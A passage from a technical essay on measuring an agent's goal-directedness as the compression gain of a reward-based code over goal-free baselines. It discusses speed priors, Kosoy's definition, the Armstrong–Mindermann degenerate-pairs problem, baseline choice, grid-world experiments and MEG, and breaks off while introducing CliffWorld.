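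A speed prior makes the baseline give less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that their version can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Shortest routes through a maze can be computed in polynomial time, so such a baseline could learn to predict the agent in the maze without being told about the exit. Harder planning problems leave more room for a gain from knowing the goal. But a real agent computes its own moves in a reasonable time, so the baseline always includes a program that copies the agent's mechanism, and the penalty for that program's length and running time limits the gain.

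The baseline also remains theoretical. Filan and colleagues show that their prior takes doubly exponential time to compute, and that no polynomial-time method exists. They prove that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior predicts deterministic sequences well, but leave open how well it predicts random ones, which include the actions of any agent that randomly departs from its best move.

Counting the reward's bits twice, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, does little in chess to make up for leaving out the planner's bits. It adds only 800 bits, while the gain is about 399,000 bits over the training program and billions of bits over the network.

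### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy treats the difficulty of planning as the quantity to measure. In Kosoy's definition, a program produces a Boolean circuit, and the circuit computes the policy's actions one step at a time. Running the program corresponds to training an agent, and running the circuit corresponds to using the trained agent. The complexity C combines five quantities:

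| Quantity | How it is measured |
|---|---|
| Description length | Length of the program |
| Computing time | Size of the circuit |
| Computing space | Depth of the circuit, or the logarithm of its number of internal states if that is larger |
| Precomputation time | Time the program takes to produce the circuit |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program needs |

C is a weighted sum of these quantities, using the logarithms of the two times. Because of the logarithm, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

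A policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments. D(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly the number of extra bits needed to encode what ζ₀ generates with a code designed for ζ. It penalises unusual beliefs. A prior that treats one map as certain has an infinite divergence, because ζ₀ also allows other maps, so the definition can only attribute to an agent beliefs that leave some doubt.

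Comparing a policy with every policy that does at least as well prevents a random policy from scoring high on a trivial reward. For example, the coin-toss table of 64 moves is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. The table takes 128 bits to store and the reward takes almost none, so simply subtracting one from the other would credit the table with more than 100 bits of intelligence. But "always move left" is also optimal for this reward. The definition uses whichever policy takes the fewest bits among those that do at least as well, so the table's g for this reward is about zero.

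The same comparison limits the score in chess. Suppose that memory adds no bits, that each doubling of either time adds 1 bit, and that a program for exhaustive search takes 1,000 bytes. The program adds 8,000 bits, and a search through 10^120 games adds about 400 bits for each of the two times. No player can be better at winning than exhaustive search, so even a perfect player's g for this goal is at most about 8,000 bits. If each doubling adds 100 bits, the limit rises to about 87,000. The limit for the maze hardly changes, because finding a shortest path takes few steps. Unlike the compression gain, g doesn't grow with the number of recorded moves, since it depends on the whole policy.

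Kosoy originally added the penalties in C because of the constant limit on what a goal can save, but later found that the definition also works with plain K in place of C. In this unbounded version, ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable and weights every computable environment by its simplicity. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no program can match, follows the optimal policy for ζ₀. AIXI's prior has zero divergence, so its g is infinite.

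The constant limit still shows where such a score comes from. The optimal policy for U and ζ is one of the policies π′, and its complexity is at most K(U) + K(ζ) + c. Putting this into the definition gives

g ≤ K(ζ) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) + c.

Apart from the constant, the whole score comes from a prior that is close to ζ₀ but takes many bits to write down. In the unbounded version, an agent therefore scores well mainly by having broad and accurate beliefs about which environments are possible, and gains little from pursuing a simple goal in a familiar place. A computable agent can never score more than its own complexity, because the agent's own program does exactly as well as the agent.

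In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, a later version appears as the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise it in one formula:

g(π) = sup over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π under the utility function u, and the universal machine M supplies the prior. Xu and Rivera note that policies drawn at random score close to zero. They also note that the definition is hard to compute because it requires a search over all utility functions and universal machines.

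### Does a wrapper defeat the definition?

In an online exchange about the original definition, a commenter pointed out that the reward for following a policy consists of the policy itself plus very little else. Any policy could therefore count as the pursuit of a reward, with almost no extra length or computing time.

Kosoy replied that the wrapper reward is about as complex as the policy, so it yields a g of about zero. A high g requires a reward that is much simpler than any policy that performs as well. The commenter objected that the policy could never be much more complex than the reward, because one can extract the policy from its wrapper, so any trick that shortens the reward should also shorten the policy. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapper reward but said it isn't true of other rewards.

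Kosoy's answer seems right. A program can read the policy directly out of a wrapper, but to get from "reach checkmate" to a good move it has to search, and C counts the computation that the search takes. With plain K and a simple computable prior, that computation would not count, and the commenter's inequality would hold for every reward, up to the length of the planner. Kosoy's answer therefore depends on counting computation or, in the unbounded version, on the special treatment of the prior.

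### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows an agent's complete policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward. The planner may be irrational in any way. They conclude that a preference for simple explanations would not lead the observer to the right pair.

Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward can produce any policy π. The first pairs an indifferent planner, which ignores its reward and returns π, with a reward of zero. The second pairs the greedy planner with a reward for following π. The third pairs a planner that always takes the worst immediate action with the negative of that reward. All three are nearly as simple as any pair that produces π can be, because running a planner on its reward gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π, and a few lines of code turn π into each of the three. Reversing both the planner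 and the reward of any pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the pair's description length.

One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. Alice may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each predicts the call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's hand.

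Counting running time doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. With the reward for following π, the greedy planner has to run π once for every possible action, but a planner can be written to detect this kind of reward, extract the program for π and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other degenerate pairs to meet that requirement, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the rest.

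They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. The policy already contains the resulting choices. The reasonable pair adds a judgement about which part of each choice is bias and which is preference, but a code that minimises length would leave this judgement out because it doesn't improve the prediction of any action.

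The compression gain can still be useful despite this result, because a reward-based code normally fixes the planner in advance. This rules out the indifferent planner, and the reward for following π is too long to save anything. But which goal the code singles out then depends largely on the fixed planner. If the code could also choose a planner that always picks the worst move, one extra bit would turn "seeks the exit competently" into "tries to avoid the exit and always gets it wrong", with the same predictions. The gain is therefore evidence about the goal only if we assume that the agent plans roughly like the code's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observing the agent's behaviour can't establish them.

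*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disputes their broader conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Kosoy had earlier conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a nearly unique goal in a practical sense, meaning that if two pairs of utility function and prior both give the policy a high g, the best policy for one pair is also nearly the best for the other. Someone objected that this would still not identify the utility function. Kosoy answered that the aim was to find behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, which doesn't require identifying it. Kosoy added that the conjecture was probably false as stated but might hold in another form.

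## Choosing the goal-free model to compare against

Nobody can run an ideal compressor, so an observer has to choose a goal-free model as the baseline, and that choice can change whether the compression gain is positive or negative. For the 100 moves in the 64-cell maze, the reward-based code takes 72.5 bits. Its gain is 127.5 bits over uniform guessing, 69.9 bits over a model that uses the previous move, and −9.7 bits over a neural network that has already learned to imitate the agent. All three gains are correct because each is measured against a different baseline.

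### Uniform guessing

Uniform guessing takes 2 bits per move and requires no learning from the record. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measure how well neural networks compress image labels, and use the uniform code as a sanity check on their other codes. MEG uses uniform guessing as its only baseline. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. They prove that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions at each decision, which is 2 bits per move in the maze.

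A gain over uniform guessing shows that the goal predicts some regularity in the moves, but a simple habit may predict the same regularity. Suppose the maze is a single corridor of 64 cells with the exit at the left end, and the agent moves left 100 times over several runs. Naming the exit takes 6 bits and recording that all 100 moves were optimal takes 6.7, so the gain over uniform guessing is 187.3 bits. A goal-free model could instead be that the agent always moves left. Naming the direction takes 2 bits and recording that there were no exceptions takes 6.7, so the goal's gain over this model is −4 bits.

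### Counting what follows each context

A context model keeps a count, for each context, of how often each action followed it. Orseau and colleagues average over the unknown probabilities in each context with equal weight, just as they do over ε. The probability of the whole record is then a product with one factor for each context c:

(A − 1)! × T(c,1)! × … × T(c,A)! / (T(c) + A − 1)!

A is the number of possible actions, T(c,i) is the number of times action i followed context c, and T(c) is the total for that context. As with ε, this gives the same length as encoding the actions one at a time. Action i then has probability (T(c,i) + 1)/(T(c) + A), where the counts cover only the actions encoded so far. Adding 1 gives an action that has not yet occurred a probability above zero.

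In the maze, let the context be the previous move (sender and reader agree on a stand-in for the first one). Each of the four contexts occurs 25 times, followed by one move 19 times and by each of the other three moves twice. The most frequent move is usually a repeat of the previous one because the maze has corridors. Each context contributes a factor of 3! × 19! × 2! × 2! × 2! / 28!, which is 35.6 bits, so the record takes 142.4 bits and the gain is 69.9 bits. Nearly half of the gain over uniform guessing came from the agent's tendency to keep going in the same direction.

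This baseline tests whether the goal predicts more than the agent's short-term habits do. A longer context can capture longer habits, but each context needs its own counts, and there are 16 contexts of two moves and 64 of three. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses a bound for a closely related estimator. Under that bound, learning the probabilities in one context adds at most (A − 1)/2 × log(n + 1) bits plus a constant, for A actions and n visits. With four actions and 25 visits, the first term is 7.1 bits. In the maze, learning actually adds 6.2 bits per context, so a record of 100 moves can't support many contexts.

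A context can also include what the agent observes. For a simulated grid, Orseau and colleagues use a baseline whose context is the last move and the kind of cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of four coloured balloons). This gives 24 contexts, none of which includes the agent's position.

### General-purpose compressors

With a general-purpose compressor, the observer doesn't have to choose the contexts. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm of 1978 (LZ78) splits a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string not yet in its dictionary. For example, it splits "abracadabra" into a, b, r, ac, ad, ab and ra (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2011, *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models*). The same paper describes how to turn LZ78 into a predictor, and *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (2024) likewise scores LZ78 by the probability it gives to each next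 symbol.

The LZ78 predictor stores the phrases in a tree. With four possible moves, the tree starts with four leaves, and each new phrase replaces one leaf with four. The predictor treats all leaves as equally likely, so the k-th phrase takes log₂(3k + 1) bits. A hundred identical moves split into 13 phrases of increasing length and an unfinished one, and take 56 bits, compared with 17.4 for the context model. A record with as little repetition as possible splits into 41 phrases and takes more than 230 bits, which is more than the plain list takes. To match the context model's 142.4 bits on the maze record, LZ78 would have to split it into at most 27 phrases, averaging nearly four moves each. Whether it does depends on the order of the moves, which the counts don't determine.

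Context-tree weighting avoids much of this slowness. It averages over all the ways of choosing how far back to look, up to some maximum, and over the probabilities in each context. In the standard version, each context has an even chance of being extended by one more move. Looking back exactly one move takes one extension and four decisions to stop, so that choice has weight 2^−5 and adds at most 5 bits to the code length. The method also uses a slightly different rule for the counts. With both differences included, the maze record takes at most about 148 bits, and the observer doesn't have to specify in advance that one move back is enough.

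Context-tree weighting is a better baseline than Lempel-Ziv for testing whether a goal predicts more than the order of past actions, because a gain over Lempel-Ziv partly measures how slowly that compressor learns. Begleiter and colleagues cite a bound on LZ78's excess code length per symbol that shrinks only as 1/ln n. The corresponding bound for context-tree weighting is close to the theoretical minimum, which shrinks as (log n)/n. Between 100 moves and a million, 1/ln n falls by a factor of 3 and (log n)/n by a factor of more than 3,000. Begleiter and colleagues also compared six algorithms on proteins, English text and music, and a variant of context-tree weighting was one of the two best predictors. Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, found context-tree weighting consistently the most accurate on simulated data, while Lempel-Ziv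 methods often did about as well as simply counting short words.

### A table of actions by state

The models that use only past moves can't represent "go up in cell 12 and left in cell 13". A table can, by treating each cell as a context and applying the same formula to the counts in that cell. The first move in a cell takes 2 bits. On the second visit, the same move has probability 2/5 and takes 1.3 bits, while any other move has probability 1/5 and takes 2.3 bits.

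Suppose the record covers 50 cells, each visited twice, and the agent made the same move both times in 40 of them. In the other ten, it made the best move once and a different move once, which accounts for its ten departures. The table takes 40 × 3.32 + 10 × 4.32 = 176.1 bits, so the gain is 103.6 bits. Starting each count at one-half instead of one, as context-tree weighting does, would reduce the table's total to 165.8 bits. Few readers would notice this choice, but it lowers the gain by about 10 bits.

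The table can express any policy that depends only on the cell, but on this record it takes 34 bits more than the context model, which can't express the agent's policy. This is because half of the moves are the first in their cell, where the table has no earlier moves to predict from. With ten visits to each cell and nine optimal moves out of ten, the table would take 574 bits for 500 moves, while the context model would take 626 if its proportions stayed the same. The stronger baseline therefore depends on the length of the record.

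Comparing a goal with a state table tests whether the agent's moves in different cells have something in common. The table lists the move for each cell separately, while the goal of reaching the exit predicts the right move even in cells the agent has not yet visited.

### Neural behavioural cloning

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines behavioural cloning so that the policy can use any chosen part of the state, which means the state table is already a simple clone. A neural network, unlike the table, generalises between states, so after training on many corridors it can predict what the agent will do in a new one.

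Suppose a network has trained on so many earlier runs by the same agent that it gives the best move probability 0.9 in every cell and splits the rest equally among the other moves. The 100 moves then take 62.7 bits. This is the noise floor, the lowest average any model can reach over new runs, because the agent's departures from the best move are random. The reward-based code takes 9.7 bits more, of which 6 name the exit and 3.7 come from not knowing ε in advance, so the gain is −9.7 bits. The gain would be the same for any other agent with a single exit and the same error rate, however obviously it was heading there. Comparing against a fully trained clone tests only whether a goal adds anything once the agent's behaviour is known, and a goal can't improve predictions of more of the same behaviour.

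### Counting the cost of learning

The clone reached 62.7 bits because the total left out what it took to train it. The same omission produces a stranger result with the state table. Suppose an observer fills in the table from all 100 moves and then measures how well it fits those moves. In the 40 consistent cells the recorded move has probability 1, and in the other ten each recorded move has probability 1/2. For a reader who already has the table, the record takes only 20 bits, far below the noise floor, and the gain would be −52.5. But the reader doesn't have the table, and sending it would take far more bits than it saves.

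| Model | Best fit in hindsight | Cost of learning | Total | Gain of the reward-based code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 200.0 | 0 | 200.0 | 127.5 |
| Table of actions by cell | 20.0 | 156.1 | 176.1 | 103.6 |
| Previous move as context | 117.5 | 24.9 | 142.4 | 69.9 |
| Clone with earlier training | 62.7 | not counted | 62.7 | −9.7 |
| Reward-based code | 62.7 | 9.7 | 72.5 | – |

Two-part coding, which encodes the model before the data, works well for an exit but badly for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier consider 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object. For someone who already has the images, encoding the labels by uniform guessing takes 166,000 bits, while storing the weights of an accurate network as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes more than 428 million bits. An observer who counted a cloning network's weights this way would find an enormous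 gain for almost any reward. More efficient codes for the weights help, but as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, a model can be short under one code and very long under another, and two-part coding provides no rule for choosing between them.

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and reader agree beforehand on the network's design, initial weights, training procedure and random seed. The sender encodes the first few actions with a uniform code. Both then train the network on those actions, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block. They retrain on all the actions so far before each later block, until the record ends. The reader has the same network as the sender at each step because both trained it on the same actions. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code took 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the length of the uniform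 code.

The count formulas are also prequential codes, with the model retrained after every action. The regret is the code's length minus the fit of the final model, and it is the cost of learning in the table above. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

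A large network can still be a poor baseline for a short record. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it used on the early labels. A hundred moves might not be enough for a network to catch up, and the reward's gain over the network would then be larger than its gain over uniform guessing. Blier and Ollivier recommend switching between models as the data accumulate. A simpler remedy is to average the probabilities that several baselines assign to the whole record. With equal weights on four baselines, the mixture takes at most 2 bits more than the best one, so an observer can't inflate the gain by picking a bad baseline from the four.

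### What makes a comparison fair

Both codes should use the same observations and the same map. Suppose that walls blocked two of the four moves in every cell the agent visited, and that the agent never walked into one. With the map, coding the moves with a random policy takes 1 bit each, or 100 bits in total. The reward-based code shrinks to 56.6 bits, because each departure leaves only one other possible move. The gain is then 43.4 bits instead of 127.5, since the other 84 bits came from knowing where the walls were.

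The goal-free model also needs access to what the agent sees. If the exit changes from run to run and a lamp marks it, a planner that takes the lamp into account will beat a table that lists only cells, so the table needs an entry for each combination of cell and lamp. However, the observer shouldn't give the baseline everything that the planner computes. A network that receives each neighbouring cell's distance to the exit only has to learn to prefer the smallest, which effectively makes it a reward-based code.

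Using the true map also assumes that the agent knows it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof that differences between an agent's model of its environment and the real one strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. An agent with an outdated map may walk into a dead end, and comparing it with a planner that has the correct map would make those moves look like mistakes.

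Both models must have access to any earlier training data. The runs that trained the clone would also have revealed the exit and the error rate. A reward-based code that had learned the exit and error rate from those runs would take 62.7 bits, and the gain would be zero instead of −9.7. It is also fair to train both models on the same old runs and test them on new ones, although this measures something slightly different. The reward-based model usually does better when there are few old runs, since it has much less to learn, but the two may become equally good when there are very many. A network trained on other agents may have learned that agents in mazes usually head for exits, so it should be compared with a reward-based code whose prior over exits comes from the same agents.

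The two models should also handle noise in the same way. The state table learned separate probabilities in each cell, while the reward-based code used one error rate for the whole maze. An observer can give the table a single error rate too, by storing one preferred move per cell, as in the earlier 128-bit table for the whole maze. Departures from the preferred moves then take the same number of bits in both codes, and the gain is the 100 bits for the preferred moves in the 50 visited cells minus the 6 bits for the exit, or 94 bits. If the reward-based code instead makes mistakes less likely when they lose more reward, the baseline should also be able to learn where mistakes are common.

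### Replacing a model or adding to it

All the gains so far come from replacing the baseline with a reward. An observer can also keep the baseline and add the reward to it. The incremental gain is the number of bits this saves, and it can be large even when the ordinary gain is negative.

Suppose a robot in the maze has a sticky control and carries out every command twice. Its operator gives 50 commands, all on the shortest route to the exit. Half of the 50 repeats are also on the route, and the rest run into walls. A goal-free model that predicts repeats takes 2 bits for each command and 5.7 bits to learn that every command is repeated, for a total of 105.7 bits. The reward-based code treats 25 of the 100 moves as departures from the route and takes 130.0 bits, so its gain is −24.3 bits. But if the observer uses the exit to predict the commands and the habit to predict the repeats, the record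 takes 17.3 bits, an incremental gain of 88.3 bits over the goal-free model.

The negative gain correctly shows that "it heads for the exit" describes the robot worse than "it does everything twice", but it doesn't show that the exit has nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. Most real agents probably have both goals and habits, and some models of board-game players combine imitation with search for this reason. The incremental gain also can't fall far below zero if the combined model can ignore the reward. For example, an equal-weight average of the old baseline and the new model needs at most 1 bit more to encode the actions than the old baseline alone.

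How much a goal improves compression still depends on what the baseline already contains. Adding the exit to a fully trained clone doesn't compress the actions any further, because the clone's predictions already reflect it.

### Goal-seeking behaviour that needs no goal to compress

Some agents pursue a reward in ways that a generic compressor can predict well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control simulated bodies and gave them an incentive to act predictably. One kind of agent lost some reward whenever the Lempel-Ziv compressor LZ4 needed extra space to store the agent's latest action after the earlier ones. Because the actions were continuous, the researchers rounded them to two decimal places before compressing them.

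On eight tasks, including running and swimming, these agents learned at least as fast as agents trained with a standard algorithm, and often faster. The effect disappeared when the rounding was too coarse to distinguish actions or so fine that nothing repeated. It also extended beyond repetitive movements. On three tasks with a robot arm, the agents succeeded more often and sooner than the standard ones, frequently with a single smooth movement.

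The researchers also tested how much of the behaviour the compressor could produce by itself. They let a trained agent choose the first 15 actions of an episode, then used LZ4 to generate the rest, favouring the actions it could encode most briefly. This procedure used neither the position of the body nor the reward. The generated actions still earned more reward than random ones, and on two running tasks they earned nearly as much as those of a neural network trained to predict the agent's actions.

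These agents were trained with a reward, so a reward-based code's small gain over a compressor is weak evidence that an agent has no goal. Running fast requires a rhythm, and an established rhythm predicts the next action about as well as the goal does. It is unclear how common this is, because training directly rewarded the agents for compressible actions. Saanum and colleagues also did not calculate a reward-based code, so their results don't show whether the gain would have been positive or negative. An observer could make the goal useful for prediction again by disturbing the body or changing the terrain, because a pattern of past actions contains no information about how to recover.

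### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures of goal-directedness using examples of what a formal model leaves out. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. In another, two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, so each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The work needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If a measure fails here, they say, the cause may be the model rather than the mice.

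They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that several goal-based descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

The compression gain handles the missing cheese quite well. The mouse counts as optimal whatever it does, but the goal doesn't help predict its moves, so the gain over uniform guessing is slightly negative, as it is for a reward of zero everywhere. The competing mice are harder to handle because a planner that ignores the other mouse may predict badly. The small gain would then reflect the planner more than what either mouse wants.

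Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They hold that anyone who calls a system an agent has already decided where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal. Abel and colleagues call these decisions a reference frame. They leave open how to choose one, but suggest predictive power as a possible criterion. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

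One reply is that a quantity can be relative and still definite, like the speed of a train relative to the ground. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) answers the worry about interpretation along these lines, arguing that a formal measure makes explicit both the interpretation and the candidate objectives it is relative to. Two observers who use the same record, map, planner, prior and baseline will both find a gain of 69.9 bits, whatever they believe about minds. If one reports 103.6 bits instead, they can trace the difference to the state table.

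This reply seems right about the number, but it gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, and without such a reason the number can't establish that the agent really has the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that these measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

The choice of baseline affects whether a candidate reward improves on having no goal, but not which of two candidate rewards describes the agent better. When both are tested on the same record, the baseline's code length appears in both gains and cancels out of the difference. If one exit takes 72.5 bits and another takes 150, the first is ahead by 77.5 bits whether the baseline is uniform guessing, the context model or the clone.

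## Experiments with simulated agents in grid worlds

On a small grid, an observer with the whole map can work out every optimal move and calculate a compression gain exactly. Orseau and colleagues did this for six short walks, using a goal-free model that had to learn from the record as the comparison. Later grid experiments have mostly used uniform guessing as the baseline.

### Agents and devices

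In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moves one cell at a time through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. The researchers steered the triangle themselves and chose each walk to illustrate a type of behaviour, so there was no trained agent whose goal the method could identify. The experiments only test whether the code lengths sort the walks as a person would.

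The baseline, the device model, has 24 contexts, each combining the agent's last move with the kind of cell ahead. This allows about 280 trillion fixed rules, including one that makes the agent go straight until it meets a wall and then turn. The reward-based code allows only four goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else.

The code lengths below are in nats. Uniform guessing takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move. Its total appears for the three walks whose number of moves is stated.

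| Walk | Device model | Reward-based code | Uniform guessing | Gain over the device model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.7 | −19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | – | 6.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.5 | 11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | – | −25.5 |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | – | 34.2 |
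| Changing goals, without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | – | −27.7 |
| Random, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.6 | −2.5 |

On the straight walk, the gain of 6.9 nats makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device, starting from even odds. Naming one of the four balloons takes only 1.39 nats, but the reward would still compress the walk better than the goal-free model with up to about 3,800 equally likely goals. A table of actions by cell would not have helped as a baseline, because a shortest route never visits a cell twice and the action on each first visit takes the full 1.39 nats.

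On the detour, the triangle took 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. Each move changes the distance to the balloon by at most one cell, so at least 36 of the moves went the right way. Encoding the moves with the reward still takes 11.5 fewer nats than with the device model and 19.5 fewer than with uniform guessing. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the balloon being hard to reach, which they say makes up for the wasted moves.

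Circling is the clearest case of a device. A triangle that turns the same way at every step uses only four contexts, and the device model needs between 4 and 5 nats to learn the rule in each. No balloon helps predict the moves, and the reward-based code takes 2.8 nats more than uniform guessing. The count formula gives 18.08 for 25 such turns, and the reported posterior probability implies the same value, so the printed 18.01 looks like a misprint.

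The discrepancy is much larger for wall-following, where the two code lengths differ by 25.5 nats but the reported posterior corresponds to a difference of 17.2. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, though both differences favor the device model. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but answer that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes its behavior without any intention. However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. The 45.55 nats show only that goals involving the balloons predict this walk badly, and a reward for walking beside walls might have predicted it better.

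The walk with a change of goal shows that choices on the reward side can matter as much as the baseline. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Without the switching prior, the reward-based code is 27.7 nats longer than the device model's, but with the prior it is 34.2 nats shorter. This changes the conclusion from almost certainly a device to almost certainly an agent, even though the record and the baseline are the same.

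Orseau and colleagues also tracked the probability of each goal during this walk. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for one of the three goals other than the magenta balloon, and this became clearer when it entered a corridor at step 10. The corridor led to all three, so it was still unclear which one the triangle was heading for. After the turn, the target remained uncertain until the triangle entered the middle corridor.

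### Random moves and a missing hypothesis

For the random walk, Orseau and colleagues report a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But the moves were actually chosen uniformly at random, and a uniform model encodes them in 138.6 nats, fewer than either the device or the agent model. The method considered only those two hypotheses, and the device model fit less badly. If the uniform model were added with the same prior probability as each of the others, it would get a probability of about 95 per cent, with a little under 5 per cent for the device and less than 1 per cent for the agent.

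The paper lists how often each move followed each context on this walk, for 99 of the moves, so it is possible to try other goal-free models on the same record. The count formula gives these lengths:

| Goal-free model | Nats for 99 moves |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 137.2 |
| Overall frequency of each move | 141.2 |
| Last move and cell ahead (the device model) | 141.6 |
| Last move only | 145.8 |

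At 144.1 nats, the reward-based code is longer than those of the first three models and 1.7 nats shorter than that of the last. An observer who had chosen the last move as the context would therefore have concluded, with 84 per cent probability, that a randomly moving triangle was an agent with a goal. The device model did better partly by luck. For example, after moving up and meeting a wall, the triangle went right all four times. Including uniform guessing among the baselines would have prevented the mistake without requiring extra data.

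### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To define MEG, MacDermott and colleagues start with a utility function and consider every average utility that some policy can reach. For each of these levels, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The result is a family of policies that runs from the best possible play through uniform guessing to the worst possible play. The MEG of an agent's policy π is how much better the best-fitting member of this family, π′, predicts the agent than a uniform guess does:

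MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average under π of Σ [ln π′(a | s) − ln(1/A)].

The sum covers all the decisions in one run, and A is the number of available actions. In a Markov decision process, the family consists of the soft-optimal policies, so finding the maximum means fitting β.

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or about 0.28 bits per decision. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

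Suppose instead that the cheese is on the right in 80 per cent of runs, and that the mouse always goes right without looking. It gets the cheese as often as before, and its MEG is again 0.19 nats. A goal-free model that always predicts "right" is perfectly accurate for this mouse, so treating the cheese as its goal cannot improve the prediction. The MEG calculation does not include a comparison with that model.

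With a known utility function in a Markov decision process, MEG depends on the policy only through its average total utility. The log-probability of a move under the soft-optimal policy is β times the difference between the move's value and the soft maximum for that state. When we add these terms over a run, the soft maxima cancel on average from one step to the next, leaving β times the difference between the agent's average total utility and a number that is the same for every policy. Two agents with the same average total utility therefore have the same MEG, even if one plans and the other follows a habit.

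MEG can't be negative, because its family of models always includes uniform guessing. The reward-based code can be longer than the code for uniform guessing, and was 5.5 nats longer for the random walk, because its length includes the bits for the utility function and β, which MEG leaves out. MacDermott and colleagues also allow an observer to replace the average under π with an average over recorded runs, and call this estimate unbiased. But if β is fitted to the same runs, the estimate is biased slightly upward, by about half a nat in total for a long record of random behaviour.

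MEG is at most ln A per decision for any policy. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent reaches this limit if its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one. An agent that plays perfectly scores lower when many routes are equally good. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, since an agent without the goal might also have taken one of those routes.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result for the case where the utility function is unknown. If every effect of the agent's decisions on a later outcome passes through certain earlier variables, then MEG for those variables is at least as high as MEG for the outcome. In their example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. An observer can thus find evidence of a distant goal without watching until the end, but can't tell from the score whether the agent wants the intermediate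 state for its own sake.

### Policies in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one cell further up than its chosen move. The agent receives +10 in the goal cell, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

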